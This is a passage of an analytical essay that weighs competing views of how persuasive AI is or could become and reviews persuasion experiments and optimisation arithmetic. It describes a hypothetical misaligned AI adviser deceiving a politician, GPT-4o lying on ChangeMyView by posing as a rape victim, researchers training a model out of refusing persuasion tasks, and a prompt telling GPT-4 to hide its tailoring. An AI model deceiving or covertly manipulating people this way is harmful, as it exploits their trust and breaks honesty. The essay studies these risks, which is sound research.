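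The essay sets two standards for such influence. The stronger is "highly competent persuasion", in which a person is warned that an AI may lie to them, talks to it for as long as they like, and then has about an even chance of trusting it more than other sources for the next few days. The weaker is a "companion bot" with which about half of users, after some months, would have an emotional bond that affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The essay gives a 15% chance that the stronger kind becomes feasible at least a year before AI can do long-range strategic planning, and a 30% chance that the weaker kind does. It calls these numbers "very made-up", but they show that someone can take the superhuman view seriously and still think Altman's order of events unlikely.

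*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post, argues against the usual picture of a salesman working on a reluctant customer. Its example is a politician whose AI adviser has been right many times, including when it warned about an infrastructure bill and ignoring the warning cost $40 million. The adviser then reports that a longtime aide is disloyal. The politician's staff rely on the same AI, so their remarks seem to confirm the story, and when the politician asks for counter-evidence, the AI supplies the weakest available. Given the adviser's record, the politician has good reason to believe it and no particular reason to check this claim rather than the hundred true ones before it. The post claims only that AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", not that it could convince anyone that 1+1=3.

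Some of this trust already exists. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that users consistently rated ChatGPT their most trusted product from a big tech company, even when it made many more errors. According to the programme's summary, accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than a deliberate takeover. There is also slight evidence that a dishonest persuader does better after getting acquainted with the target. VICE's *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* describes a test in which 22 people texted with a chatbot and a human scammer for a week, and more of them did what the chatbot asked than what the human asked.

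Researchers also work under ethical limits that a propagandist would ignore, so experiments may understate how persuasive models can be. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, compares two tests of GPT-4o based on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, which placed it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran it on the forum itself, where its accounts seem to have reached the 98th percentile of real users. In the secret test the model also lied freely, posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. The first percentile is based on ratings and the second on changed minds, so the gap between them does not show how much the lies contributed. Linch argues that the Zurich test is more realistic because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will not follow research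 ethics either.

Some holders of the superhuman view would still be worried if all of this gave models only a small advantage over people. *slightly super persuasion will do* imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a clever one. Several talented people become attached to it and do the difficult work on its behalf, such as winning over a politician who normally avoids computers.

### The incremental view

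Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that models persuade people in experiments, but he calls that the "easy" part (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still, so better arguments will make less difference than people fear.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have signed up and agreed to a long conversation. Their willingness suggests to him that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and they treat the AI as a trusted source by default. A political canvasser, by contrast, first has to get people to listen. Tadepalli also argues that if these models were superhuman persuaders in practice, somebody's results should show it, since every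 campaign and intelligence agency can use them. He finds no sign of this in the 2026 US midterm elections or in foreign influence operations. His claim covers only direct communication of information and opinions, and not, for example, an AI that controls what a social media platform recommends.

Some rough arithmetic shows why attention matters so much. The lasting effect of a campaign on the average person it targets is

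lasting effect = share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose 2% of the people who receive a text message have a real conversation with the AI, the conversation moves them by 10 points, and 15% of that effect lasts for several months, which is about what Hackenburg and colleagues found in their follow-up. The 2% is only an illustration. The lasting effect is then 0.02 × 10 × 0.15, or 0.03 points per person targeted. An optimiser that doubled the model's persuasiveness would raise this to 0.06 points. A prompt search that scores finished conversations optimises only the 10-point shift.

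People also resist persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* makes this point best, in setting out reasons to doubt its own thesis. Humans evolved among other humans who gained by manipulating them, so there should be few easy tricks left to discover. Deliberate attempts to find some, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, achieved little. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite all the persuasive material that reached them.

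Political scientists call the finding that campaigns change few votes "minimal effects". In a 2020 paper that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck drew on 59 experiments with political ads and concluded that the ads' effects are small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". If they are right, this undercuts both halves of the argument for superhuman persuasion, because optimising a message or tailoring it to its receiver would make little difference.

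Hewitt and colleagues found that ads differ in their effects by about 50% of the average effect, but that average is small, so the differences are small too. Suppose an optimiser always found an ad two standard deviations better than average. By their figures, the effect would rise from 2.3 to 5.1 points in the 2018 races and from 0.8 to 1.4 points in the 2020 presidential race, as measured in surveys rather than on air. The weak point of this argument is that people made all those ads. The spread among them shows how much an optimiser could gain by picking the best of what campaigns produce, but a model might write something outside that range. Conversations with AI have already produced larger effects than these ads did.

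Gains from revising a prompt also tend to shrink, because the first revision of a bad prompt corrects an obvious omission and later ones adjust details. Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA could not improve newer models on questions they already answered well. There may also be a low limit on how persuasive a message can be. Machines far outperform people mainly in fields with fixed rules and a clear score, such as chess. A persuader's results depend heavily on the listener's mood, friends and other reading, and a listener who notices the attempt may resist it.

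### The volume view

Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest instead that AI has already surpassed expert persuaders, but by doing more of what debaters already know how to do. In text conversations, it shifted opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, apparently because it made far more factual claims. Its lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

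The number of conversations AI can hold could matter even more than the number of claims it makes in each. Skilled persuaders have always been scarce. A campaign can hire only so many canvassers, and a fraud or influence operation needs workers to write to its targets. Hackenburg and colleagues expect AI to provide "a surfeit of skilled advocacy". Because AI was more persuasive than both experts and laypeople, an organisation could use it to replace its professionals in text-based campaigns rather than assist them.

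Skilled advocacy of this sort is cheap to produce, but most of the money still goes on getting the message to people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million would persuade between about 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That would be enough to decide a close race, but the saving is much smaller than the price of generating text would suggest.

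People who hold the volume view therefore worry most about who controls the AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways power could concentrate. Large companies, well-funded campaigns and governments already spend the most on influencing opinion, and they may also get the best systems. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions their models will argue for, and that could settle a contest in which both sides rely on AI.

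In *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark asks who should have the capability. If the market allocates it, advertising and marketing will become much more effective, perhaps with harmful side effects. If only governments have it, authoritarian ones could use it to stay in power. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the experiments used, so he is one of the suppliers whose influence is in question.

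Cheap persuasion could also spread power more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that small charities and grassroots activists could compete with richer rivals, and that people might become better informed, provided the claims are accurate and listeners can absorb them. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so AI could improve on it without being perfectly accurate.

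The same discussion lists several things that could limit AI persuasion. Platforms and messaging services can require proof of identity, which would keep AI persuaders from reaching many of their targets. Audiences might learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-written, although experiments with labels have so far found no such effect. People's attention remains limited, and few will give a stranger 14 minutes without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues present the concentration of power as a possibility, and they largely agree with Simon and Tadepalli about attention.

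### Where Linch's estimate falls

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, divides persuasive ability into four tiers:

1. the median human
2. the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating
3. the human peak, for which his examples include Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation
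4. genuinely superhuman, which means meaningfully better than the peak in several important respects

He places current AI between the first two tiers, with moderate uncertainty. This is close to the incremental view of the present, and he holds it for a similar reason. He grants that models beat professionals in experiments, but gives more weight to his general impression that AI persuasion has had little reach or effect in the world. He disagrees with Simon and Tadepalli about the experiments, which he thinks may understate what the latest models can do as well as overstate what they achieve.

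Much of the disagreement between Linch and the volume view comes from Linch's broader definition of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a model can shift an opinion or prompt a donation in one text conversation. Linch also includes building relationships, capturing attention, founding ideologies and deceiving people. Both views would be right if a model were the best in the world at the first task and mediocre at the rest. Simon defines persuasion more narrowly than either, as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and he counts deception as manipulation. If a model won followers by inventing a tragic past, Linch would count that as persuasive skill and Simon would not.

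### What each view says to the others

Supporters of the superhuman view have a good answer on attention. Simon and Tadepalli describe a persuader who approaches strangers, but people start conversations with an assistant themselves, and hundreds of millions of them talk to chatbots every week. Altman said on Conversations with Tyler that he wants OpenAI's product to connect to all of a user's services and get to know them over their life. With an assistant as the persuader, the share who engage in the arithmetic above would be close to 100%, and each new conversation could renew an effect that had begun to fade.

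A supporter of the incremental view can reply that people trust an assistant because it doesn't seem to be selling anything. In the same interview, Altman said it would probably be "catastrophic" for ChatGPT's relationship with the user if it took payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one. The risk of losing trust protects users only if they find out about the deception. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that they often would not, since an assistant that summarises the user's news and mail also decides which objections the user reads. A rival AI might expose the deception, but the user would then have to decide which AI to believe.

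The incremental view's strongest objection is that persuasion is easy to measure only in the short term, by asking people what they think a few minutes after a conversation. Lasting effects are much smaller. By the rule of thumb, telling a prompt with a lasting effect of 2.5 points from one with an effect of 2 would take about 40,000 people per prompt, and each round would also require months of waiting. *Risks from AI persuasion* concedes that immediate answers are a poor training signal, but expects companies to get better data as people talk to the same AI regularly. A company with millions of daily users could perhaps run such tests, but a campaign would have to optimise for the immediate effect and hope that it predicts the lasting one.

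Someone who expects superhuman persuasion can object to the volume view because the attitude experiments tested only one approach, providing information, which earlier research had found most effective. The finding that volume works best may therefore only describe the best strategy researchers have thought of so far. Supporters of the volume view can reply that it can explain the results without undiscovered strategies, and that a machine doesn't need such strategies to change society if it can hold a competent conversation with everyone at once.

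This is also its answer to the incremental view. A small effect per conversation can add up to a large influence if one side has far more conversations than the other. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital messages vary much more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade. Simon's bottleneck then gives power to anyone who already has the public's attention, such as the owner of a popular chatbot, because it doesn't constrain them. But rivals can buy cheap persuasion too. If every campaign sends ten times as many messages to people who have no more time to read them, many of the extra messages will cancel each other out or go unread.

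### Four points of disagreement

The views imply different predictions on four points that experiments or field evidence can test. Few of these writers have made forecasts this specific, so some of the predictions below are inferred from the premises of their views.

| | Superhuman view | Incremental view | Volume view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much optimisation adds | Gains that keep growing with more trials | Early gains that soon level off | Gains mainly from prompts and training that add information |
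| How much personalisation adds | A lot, and more as the AI gets to know someone | Little, because people respond to messages in similar ways | Little compared with the amount of information |
| Whether AI beats experts, and how | Yes, by a widening margin and eventually with methods no human uses | Yes, but only with willing listeners | Yes, by making more claims in the same time |
| Whether effects hold outside experiments | Weakly now, strongly once people rely on AI advisers | Barely, because attention and resistance limit them | Modestly per contact, with large totals for whoever controls the most contacts |

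A large gain from optimisation would not by itself favour the superhuman view. If post-training made a model 50% more persuasive but also led it to make 50% more claims, the gain would be what we'd expect under the volume view. Stronger evidence for the superhuman view would be a model that became much more persuasive without adding information, or gains that continued over many rounds of optimisation and held up on new people.

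A finding that personalising messages by age, sex and party affiliation adds little would not refute the superhuman view, because its holders rely mainly on a model getting to know someone over months. No experiment with a single 14-minute conversation can test that. The finding would fit the other two views well, but it would not help to choose between them.

All three views are compatible with AI beating experts in text, so the cause of its lead matters more than the size. If the lead disappears when the AI is limited to human typing speed, that suggests volume is the cause. The incremental view is supported if the lead disappears when listeners are free to leave the conversation.

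Real-world evidence bears most directly on Tadepalli's claim that AI persuasion does not work in practice. A single well-documented case of AI swinging an election would refute that claim. Altman's forecast is harder to test because it has no date. He predicts only that superhuman persuasion will arrive well before superhuman general intelligence, so elections in which AI has no visible effect cannot refute the forecast. It would fail if AI became superhuman at general intelligence while people could still match it at changing minds.

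## How much optimisation adds to persuasion

The simplest way to optimise a message is to write many versions, test them all and use the one that scores best. The gain depends on how many versions there are, how much they differ in persuasiveness, and how accurately the test measures those differences. These three factors also help explain the results of more elaborate methods, such as having a reward model choose each reply in a conversation.

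### Picking the best of many

If the true effects of a large set of messages follow a bell curve with an SD of 1 point, the best of ten messages will on average beat the mean by 1.5 points, the best of 100 by 2.5 and the best of 1,000 by 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, because very few messages lie far out in the tail of the curve. The best of a million would lead by only about 4.9 points.

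These figures assume a test that measures every effect exactly. In a real test, the message with the top score has usually been lucky as well as good, so the gain is smaller:

expected gain = E(n) × SD × r

SD is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, and r is the correlation between test scores and true effects. E(n) is how many SDs above the average message the best of n messages scores in a perfect test (1.5 for ten messages, 2.5 for 100). If a test's only flaw is that it samples a limited number of people, r is SD divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

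For example, if a campaign tests each of 100 messages on 1,000 people, and people's answers have an SD of 25 points, the sampling error in each message's score has an SD of 25/√1,000, or 0.79 points. Independent variances add, so the scores have an SD of √(1² + 0.79²), or 1.27 points. r is therefore 1/1.27, or 0.78, which reduces the expected gain from 2.5 points to about 2.0. The table shows the gain in points for other combinations.

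| Messages tested | Perfect test | 1,000 people per message | 100 people per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Testing more messages can reduce the gain if the campaign has to divide the same number of people among them. With 100,000 people in total, testing 10 messages gains 1.5 points, testing 100 gains 2.0, and testing 1,000 gains only 1.2. Using a language model to write many drafts at low cost therefore helps only if the campaign can also screen them at low cost. A simulated audience could do this even if its scores had a correlation of just 0.3 with real effects. The highest-scoring of 1,000 messages would still be about 1 point better than average, without any testing on people.

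The possible gain also depends on the SD of the ads' effects. With an SD of 1.4 points, as for the 2018 ads in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, a perfect test of 1,000 ads would add 4.5 points. With an SD of 0.3 points, as for the 2020 presidential ads, it would add only 1 point.

This arithmetic also assumes a bell curve. If persuasion worked like the complex engine in the superhuman argument, with a few exact versions far better than anything similar, a large search would gain more than the arithmetic allows. An archive of 617 ads is too small to rule out such a one-in-a-million message.

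### Why repeated search can go further

Picking from a fixed set of messages can't yield anything better than the best one in the set. Optimisers such as GEPA and DebateQD write new candidates based on the previous winners, so the whole range of candidates can improve from one round to the next.

Suppose a search runs for ten rounds, and in each round a model writes ten variations on the last winner. If these vary around the winner as widely as the first ten messages varied around their average, each round adds 1.5 points. The search then gains 15 points from 100 messages, compared with 2.5 for picking the best of 100 messages written in a single batch.

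Such a large gain is unlikely, because most changes to a good message make it worse, and the changes that help tend to become smaller. If the spread halves in each round, the rounds add 1.5 points, then 0.8, then 0.4, and the total never exceeds 3.1. Sampling error reduces the total further, to about 1.8 points with 1,000 people per message. This is slightly less than the campaign would gain by testing all 100 messages at once on the same number of people. By the third round, the candidates are so similar that the test can barely distinguish them.

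The superhuman and incremental views therefore differ largely on how quickly a search stops finding useful variations. DebateQD's ratings rose fastest in the first five generations, which suggests that gains slow somewhat, but a model judged those debates.

### Testing the levers on people

The most direct evidence on people comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In it, Hackenburg and colleagues report three experiments, run in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants, 19 models, 707 political stances and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Simon puts the number of participants at more than 42,000. Some participants had more than one conversation, so the 76,977 figure probably counts responses rather than people.

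As in the group's 2026 experiments, participants rated their agreement before and after a conversation. They also explained their view in a text box beforehand, then exchanged two to ten messages with a model that argued for a set stance. They could stop after the second exchange and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

Software randomly chose the model, one of eight prompts, and whether the model had information about the participant. In the later experiments, it also randomly chose whether the model had extra training or help aimed at persuasion. This let the researchers estimate each factor's effect separately. The table gives the main results, in points on the agreement scale.

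| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Information prompt instead of the basic prompt | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model picks the replies (OpenAI and xAI models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Ten times the computing for initial training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |

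Having a conversation added more than any of the prompts. With GPT-4o, a written message had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation added another 2.9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found in the US that messages designed to make people think through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues describe that work as smaller in scale, and a small experiment could easily miss a gain of 3 points. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a gain of that size takes about 1,100 people per group if answers have an SD of 25.

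### Eight prompts

The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each gave it a strategy:

- provide a lot of facts and evidence
- tell stories and share personal experiences
- show that similar or important people agree
- connect the stance to the listener's moral values (moral reframing)
- draw out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing)
- use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament

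The eighth prompt described all these strategies and left the model free to use any or none of them.

The information prompt did best, with an average effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy, although both have worked for human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these strategies may suit people better than machines, for example because listeners find an AI less empathetic.

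People had chosen these strategies from the research literature, and nobody revised the prompts after seeing the results, so this was in effect a single round of picking the best of eight. The best of eight should beat the average by about 1.4 standard deviations (SDs). If the basic prompt was roughly average, the information prompt's 2.3-point lead over it implies an SD of about 1.6 points. A perfect test of 1,000 similar prompts would then find one about 5.2 points better than the basic prompt, or 3 points better than the information prompt. This is a rough extrapolation from only eight prompts, but it suggests that a much larger search of this kind would gain a few more points, and that a gain of tens of points would require prompts unlike any of these.

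### Training for persuasion

The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjusted a model's weights so that it would imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant would be persuaded. In new conversations, the persuader drafted 12 replies at each turn (20 in the third experiment), and the reward model selected which one to send. The researchers classify this as post-training, although it doesn't change the persuader's weights. It is the same best-of-n method, applied at every turn and using predictions instead of tests on people.

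This added 2.3 points for two open Llama models, which have 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The smaller model improved from about 6 points to about 9, an increase of about half, in line with the 51% in the paper's abstract. That made a model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Commercial models gained much less from the same method. The average gain was 0.6 points across two experiments, one of which showed no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar. In the formula, this means the SD was small, so picking the best draft would have added little even with a very good reward model. In their experiments, all the drafts for a reply came from the same prompt. They expect larger gains from a reward model that could compare replies written under different prompts, because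 those replies would vary more.

OpenAI's post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training, made a bigger difference than either method. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, and the gap was 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Outside estimates give the two versions the same size, so the cause is probably a change in post-training. OpenAI does not disclose its post-training methods in detail, and the experiments do not show whether it meant to make the model more persuasive. A developer could therefore release a much more persuasive model by accident.

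### Diminishing returns to model size

Larger models are generally more persuasive, but each further gain takes far more computing. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing used in its initial training. Each tenfold increase added 1.6 points across all models, and 1.8 among the open models, which the researchers had given identical post-training for conversation.

Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.3 points, with a margin of error from -1.2 to 1.9 points. Grok 3 used about 12 times as much computing as GPT-4o, by outside estimates, but it moved people by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer GPT-4o.

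Because each tenfold increase in computing adds the same gain, every further point requires far more computing than the last. Doubling an effect of 10.6 points through size alone would take nearly seven tenfold increases, or more than four million times as much computing, if the trend held that far. Hackenburg, Tappin and others also reported diminishing returns to size in an earlier paper on single political messages.

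These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could depart from the trend. In their 2026 comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues used the information strategy and found an AI effect of about 14 points, compared with 10.6 points for the same strategy in the earlier experiments. Better models could explain the increase, but so could the longer conversations and different stances.

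### All the levers together

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI would be with the best combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. They trained a statistical model to predict the average change of opinion for each combination, then used its predictions on held-out data to select the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. The observed effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed with the stance, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

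Using held-out data largely avoids the overestimate that comes from choosing a winner by a score that was partly luck. With only 500 conversations, chance could still shift the estimate by a point or two either way. The combination was about 70% more persuasive than the average condition, which is a large gain for methods that a campaign could copy, but far from the ability to convince almost anyone.

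Most of this gain could come from the amount of information. The AI made 22.5 fact-checkable claims per selected conversation, compared with 5.6 on average, though more of them were wrong. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. At that rate, the 17 extra claims would account for 5.1 of the 6.5 extra points.

The volume view fits the data on prompts well, but it leaves most of the reward model's gain unexplained. The reward model's choices added only 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models, which by the same calculation would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points they gained. It may also have chosen claims that were more relevant to the listener, or replies that were clearer or better timed, and a count of claims would not measure these differences. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise that claims and persuasion rose together,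 and estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions and 75% among the commercial models.

The rate of 0.3 points per claim may also misstate the effect of the claims themselves. Prompts were assigned at random, so they caused the differences in persuasion, but a prompt that asks for facts may also change a reply's tone, length or structure. With only eight prompts, the estimated correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an uncertainty interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

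The participants were paid volunteers rather than a representative sample of the UK. Weighting the results by age, sex and education made almost no difference. The comparison between levers is probably more reliable than the exact size of any effect.

### Optimising ads for clicks

Meta's retrained ad-writing model, AdLlama, shows what optimisation can do with a commercial score and a very large amount of data. Jiang and colleagues trained its reward model on pairs of ads that differed only in their text. The standard method for learning from such pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each text a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

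P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance that one text beats another depends on the difference between their scores, following the same curve as the Elo formula in DebateQD but in different units. If text A has a score of 1.0 and text B a score of 0.5, A has a 62% chance of getting more clicks per view than B. Training adjusts the scores so that the texts that won have high predicted probabilities of winning.

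Jiang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, and the training depends on ranking. The pairs are also imperfect experiments. Meta's delivery system favours texts that perform well, and if it also shows different texts to different people, some texts may have won partly because their audience was more responsive.

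The researchers then trained the ad-writing model to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average:

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's original text and y is the model's new version. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of a reference model. Length is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. β and α set the strength of the KL and length penalties. If α were 0.01, a 60-token text would lose 0.6 and a 30-token text would lose 0.3, so the longer text would need a reward more than 0.3 higher to score better, other things being equal.

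The length penalty counters the model's tendency to write texts that are too long. The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting into unusual language that the reward model scores too highly, as the optimiser in Wahi's example did with its stock phrases.

The trial ran from February to April 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers. AdLlama raised the click rate from roughly 3.1% with the imitation model to roughly 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The p-value was 0.03, so a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good. With the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%, so the trial provides good evidence of some improvement but only a rough estimate of its size.

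Some of the improvement may come from the larger number of texts. Advertisers with AdLlama created the same number of ads but 18.5% more variations of their text, perhaps because they liked its suggestions more. Meta's system then had more texts to choose from, which would raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. The study also compared AdLlama with another AI model, so it does not show how AdLlama would do against a professional copywriter.

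Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. But an ad can attract clicks by making people curious, or by promising more than the product delivers, without changing anyone's mind.

AdLlama is also small and old by current standards. It has 7 billion parameters and is based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues describe it as the model behind Meta's text-generation tool for advertisers, but they report no trial of a successor. It was trained on one batch of past results, and they suggest that future versions could keep learning from how their own ads perform.

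### Separating the stages of training

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested what each stage of training adds to a model's persuasiveness. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that another developer had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused instructions to be more persuasive, so they first trained it to imitate conspiracy websites, which stopped the refusals. They then trained it on persuasive arguments from a dataset published by Anthropic. Finally, they applied preference optimisation using pairs of arguments for the same claim, which made the model more likely to write like the argument that had changed more people's minds.

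The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these three stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. Each person read about ten issues, such as whether the US should keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after every text.

The conspiracy-trained model moved opinions by 0.05 more than neutral text did on the study's rating scale. Training on persuasive arguments raised this to 0.12, and preference optimisation raised it further to 0.13. The gain from persuasive arguments (0.30 SDs) was statistically significant, but the further gain from preference optimisation (0.03 SDs) could easily be chance.

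This is only weak evidence that preference optimisation does nothing. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with a true contribution anywhere from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of 0.06, and a gain of 0.06 would increase the effect by half. Both stages also used the same dataset, so the later one had little new to learn from.

It is harder to explain why GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, since a written message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Either the GPT-4 texts were unusually weak or the set-up was poor at detecting persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance, which they call an oversight.

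Supervised fine-tuning worked in this study but added almost nothing in the earlier one, probably because the starting points were so different. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold a conversation and follow an instruction to persuade. The comparison model here had learned from conspiracy websites and was trained with instructions to give an honest opinion rather than to persuade, so it had much more room to improve. The reward model likewise helped the Llama models more than the commercial ones, and GEPA helped newer models only on tasks they did badly. So far, optimisation has been best at bringing weak persuaders up to the level of good ones.

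### No trial of a prompt optimiser on people

A brief search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that scored an automatic prompt optimiser on real people, though one may exist. The evidence above comes from related methods. Hackenburg and colleagues compared fixed prompts and trained their reward model once, on conversations from the first experiment. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs once, on old click records. Dalmiere and colleagues used three stages of training, but never updated the model with the reactions of their own participants. None of these experiments can show whether an optimiser scored on people would stop improving after a few rounds or continue.

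The missing experiment would be expensive but possible. Testing ten prompts in each of ten rounds, with 1,000 people per prompt, would take 100,000 conversations, slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues collected. At nine minutes per conversation and the $20 an hour assumed in *Risks from AI persuasion*, paying participants would cost about $300,000. A company with a popular chatbot could run a similar search on its own users for much less, and would have no obligation to publish the results.

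## How much personalisation adds

A prompt search looks for the instructions that produce the most persuasive messages on average across all recipients. Those messages may still work poorly for many individual readers, and a campaign that knew enough about each reader could do better by writing to them separately. A language model can easily write all those versions, but it is less clear whether people differ enough in what persuades them for this to help, or whether the model can predict who will respond to what. In the largest experiments so far, personalised messages have done about as well as a good generic message.

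### Three ways to personalise

The simplest way to personalise a message is to put facts about the person in the prompt. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 a list of attributes of "Person X", such as age, religion and party, and asked for an argument of around 200 words that would persuade this person. They also gave the model a standing instruction to choose its arguments, tone and style to suit the attributes but never to mention them, so that readers would not notice the tailoring. The participants had supplied these facts in a survey, but a campaign could take many of them from a voter database.

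Without such a record, software can infer a person's traits from their writing and online activity. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies that predicted personal traits from Facebook likes, status updates, Reddit and Twitter posts, and pictures that people liked on Flickr. One of those studies found that a computer judged personality from likes more accurately than other people did, and a later one found that language models can infer psychological traits from status updates. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) considers a system that infers personality from the text a person reads, which would also work for people who never post anything.

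The third way to personalise is to adjust during the conversation. A chatbot can answer the objection a person has just raised, even if it knows nothing else about them. Any experiment that gives a chatbot someone's age and party therefore measures what those facts add to a conversation that is already partly personal. This adjustment may explain some of the roughly 3-point advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversations over written messages, although a conversation also has room for more claims.

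### What targeting can be worth

Targeting can only add as much as people's best messages differ:

value of targeting = average effect when each person gets their best message − average effect of the best single message

Suppose an audience has two equal groups. Message A moves the first group by 4 points and the second by 2, and message B moves them by 2 and 4. Sending everyone the same message moves the audience by an average of 3 points. Sending each group its better message moves it by 4, so targeting adds 1 point. If the campaign identifies people's groups correctly only 70% of the time, the average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2, or 3.4 points, so targeting adds only 0.4 points. If both groups respond alike, targeting adds nothing, even if the campaign identifies everyone's group correctly.

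Inferring traits adds another chance of error. Suppose software puts people in the right group 80% of the time, and the model has a 70% chance of being right about which message suits which group. People then get their better message 62% of the time on average, including cases where the two mistakes cancel out, and the expected effect is 3.24 points.

The gain also depends on how good the single message is. If a message C moves both groups by 3.5 points, perfect targeting with A and B adds only half a point. Targeting with 70% accuracy yields 3.4 points, slightly less than sending everyone C.

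A larger choice of messages raises the possible gain. The formula for picking the best of many messages, E(n) × SD × r, also applies to personalisation if the messages are equally good on average. SD is then how much people differ in their response to a particular message, apart from how persuadable they are in general, and r is the correlation between the predicted and actual differences. With ten messages and an SD of 2 points, perfect predictions would add 3 points, but predictions with a correlation of 0.2 would add only 0.6.

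Nobody can observe these individual differences directly, because reading one message changes how a person responds to the next. A campaign can compare groups instead, but if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two messages takes 2,500 people per message in each group. That comes to 10,000 people for two groups and 120,000 for 24.

In 2023, Tappin and others combined advance testing of this sort with machine learning to match messages to people. Hackenburg and Margetts call this the most extensive evaluation of microtargeting at the time. It found a significant advantage for targeting by demographic and political traits, though the advantage depended on the issue. This result would follow from the formula if the same message works best for all groups on some issues but not on others.

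A language model can skip the testing and rely on what it learned in training about groups such as young conservatives or religious pensioners. This saves a great deal of money, but the gain from personalisation then depends on whether what the model learned about them is accurate.

### The GPT-4 debates

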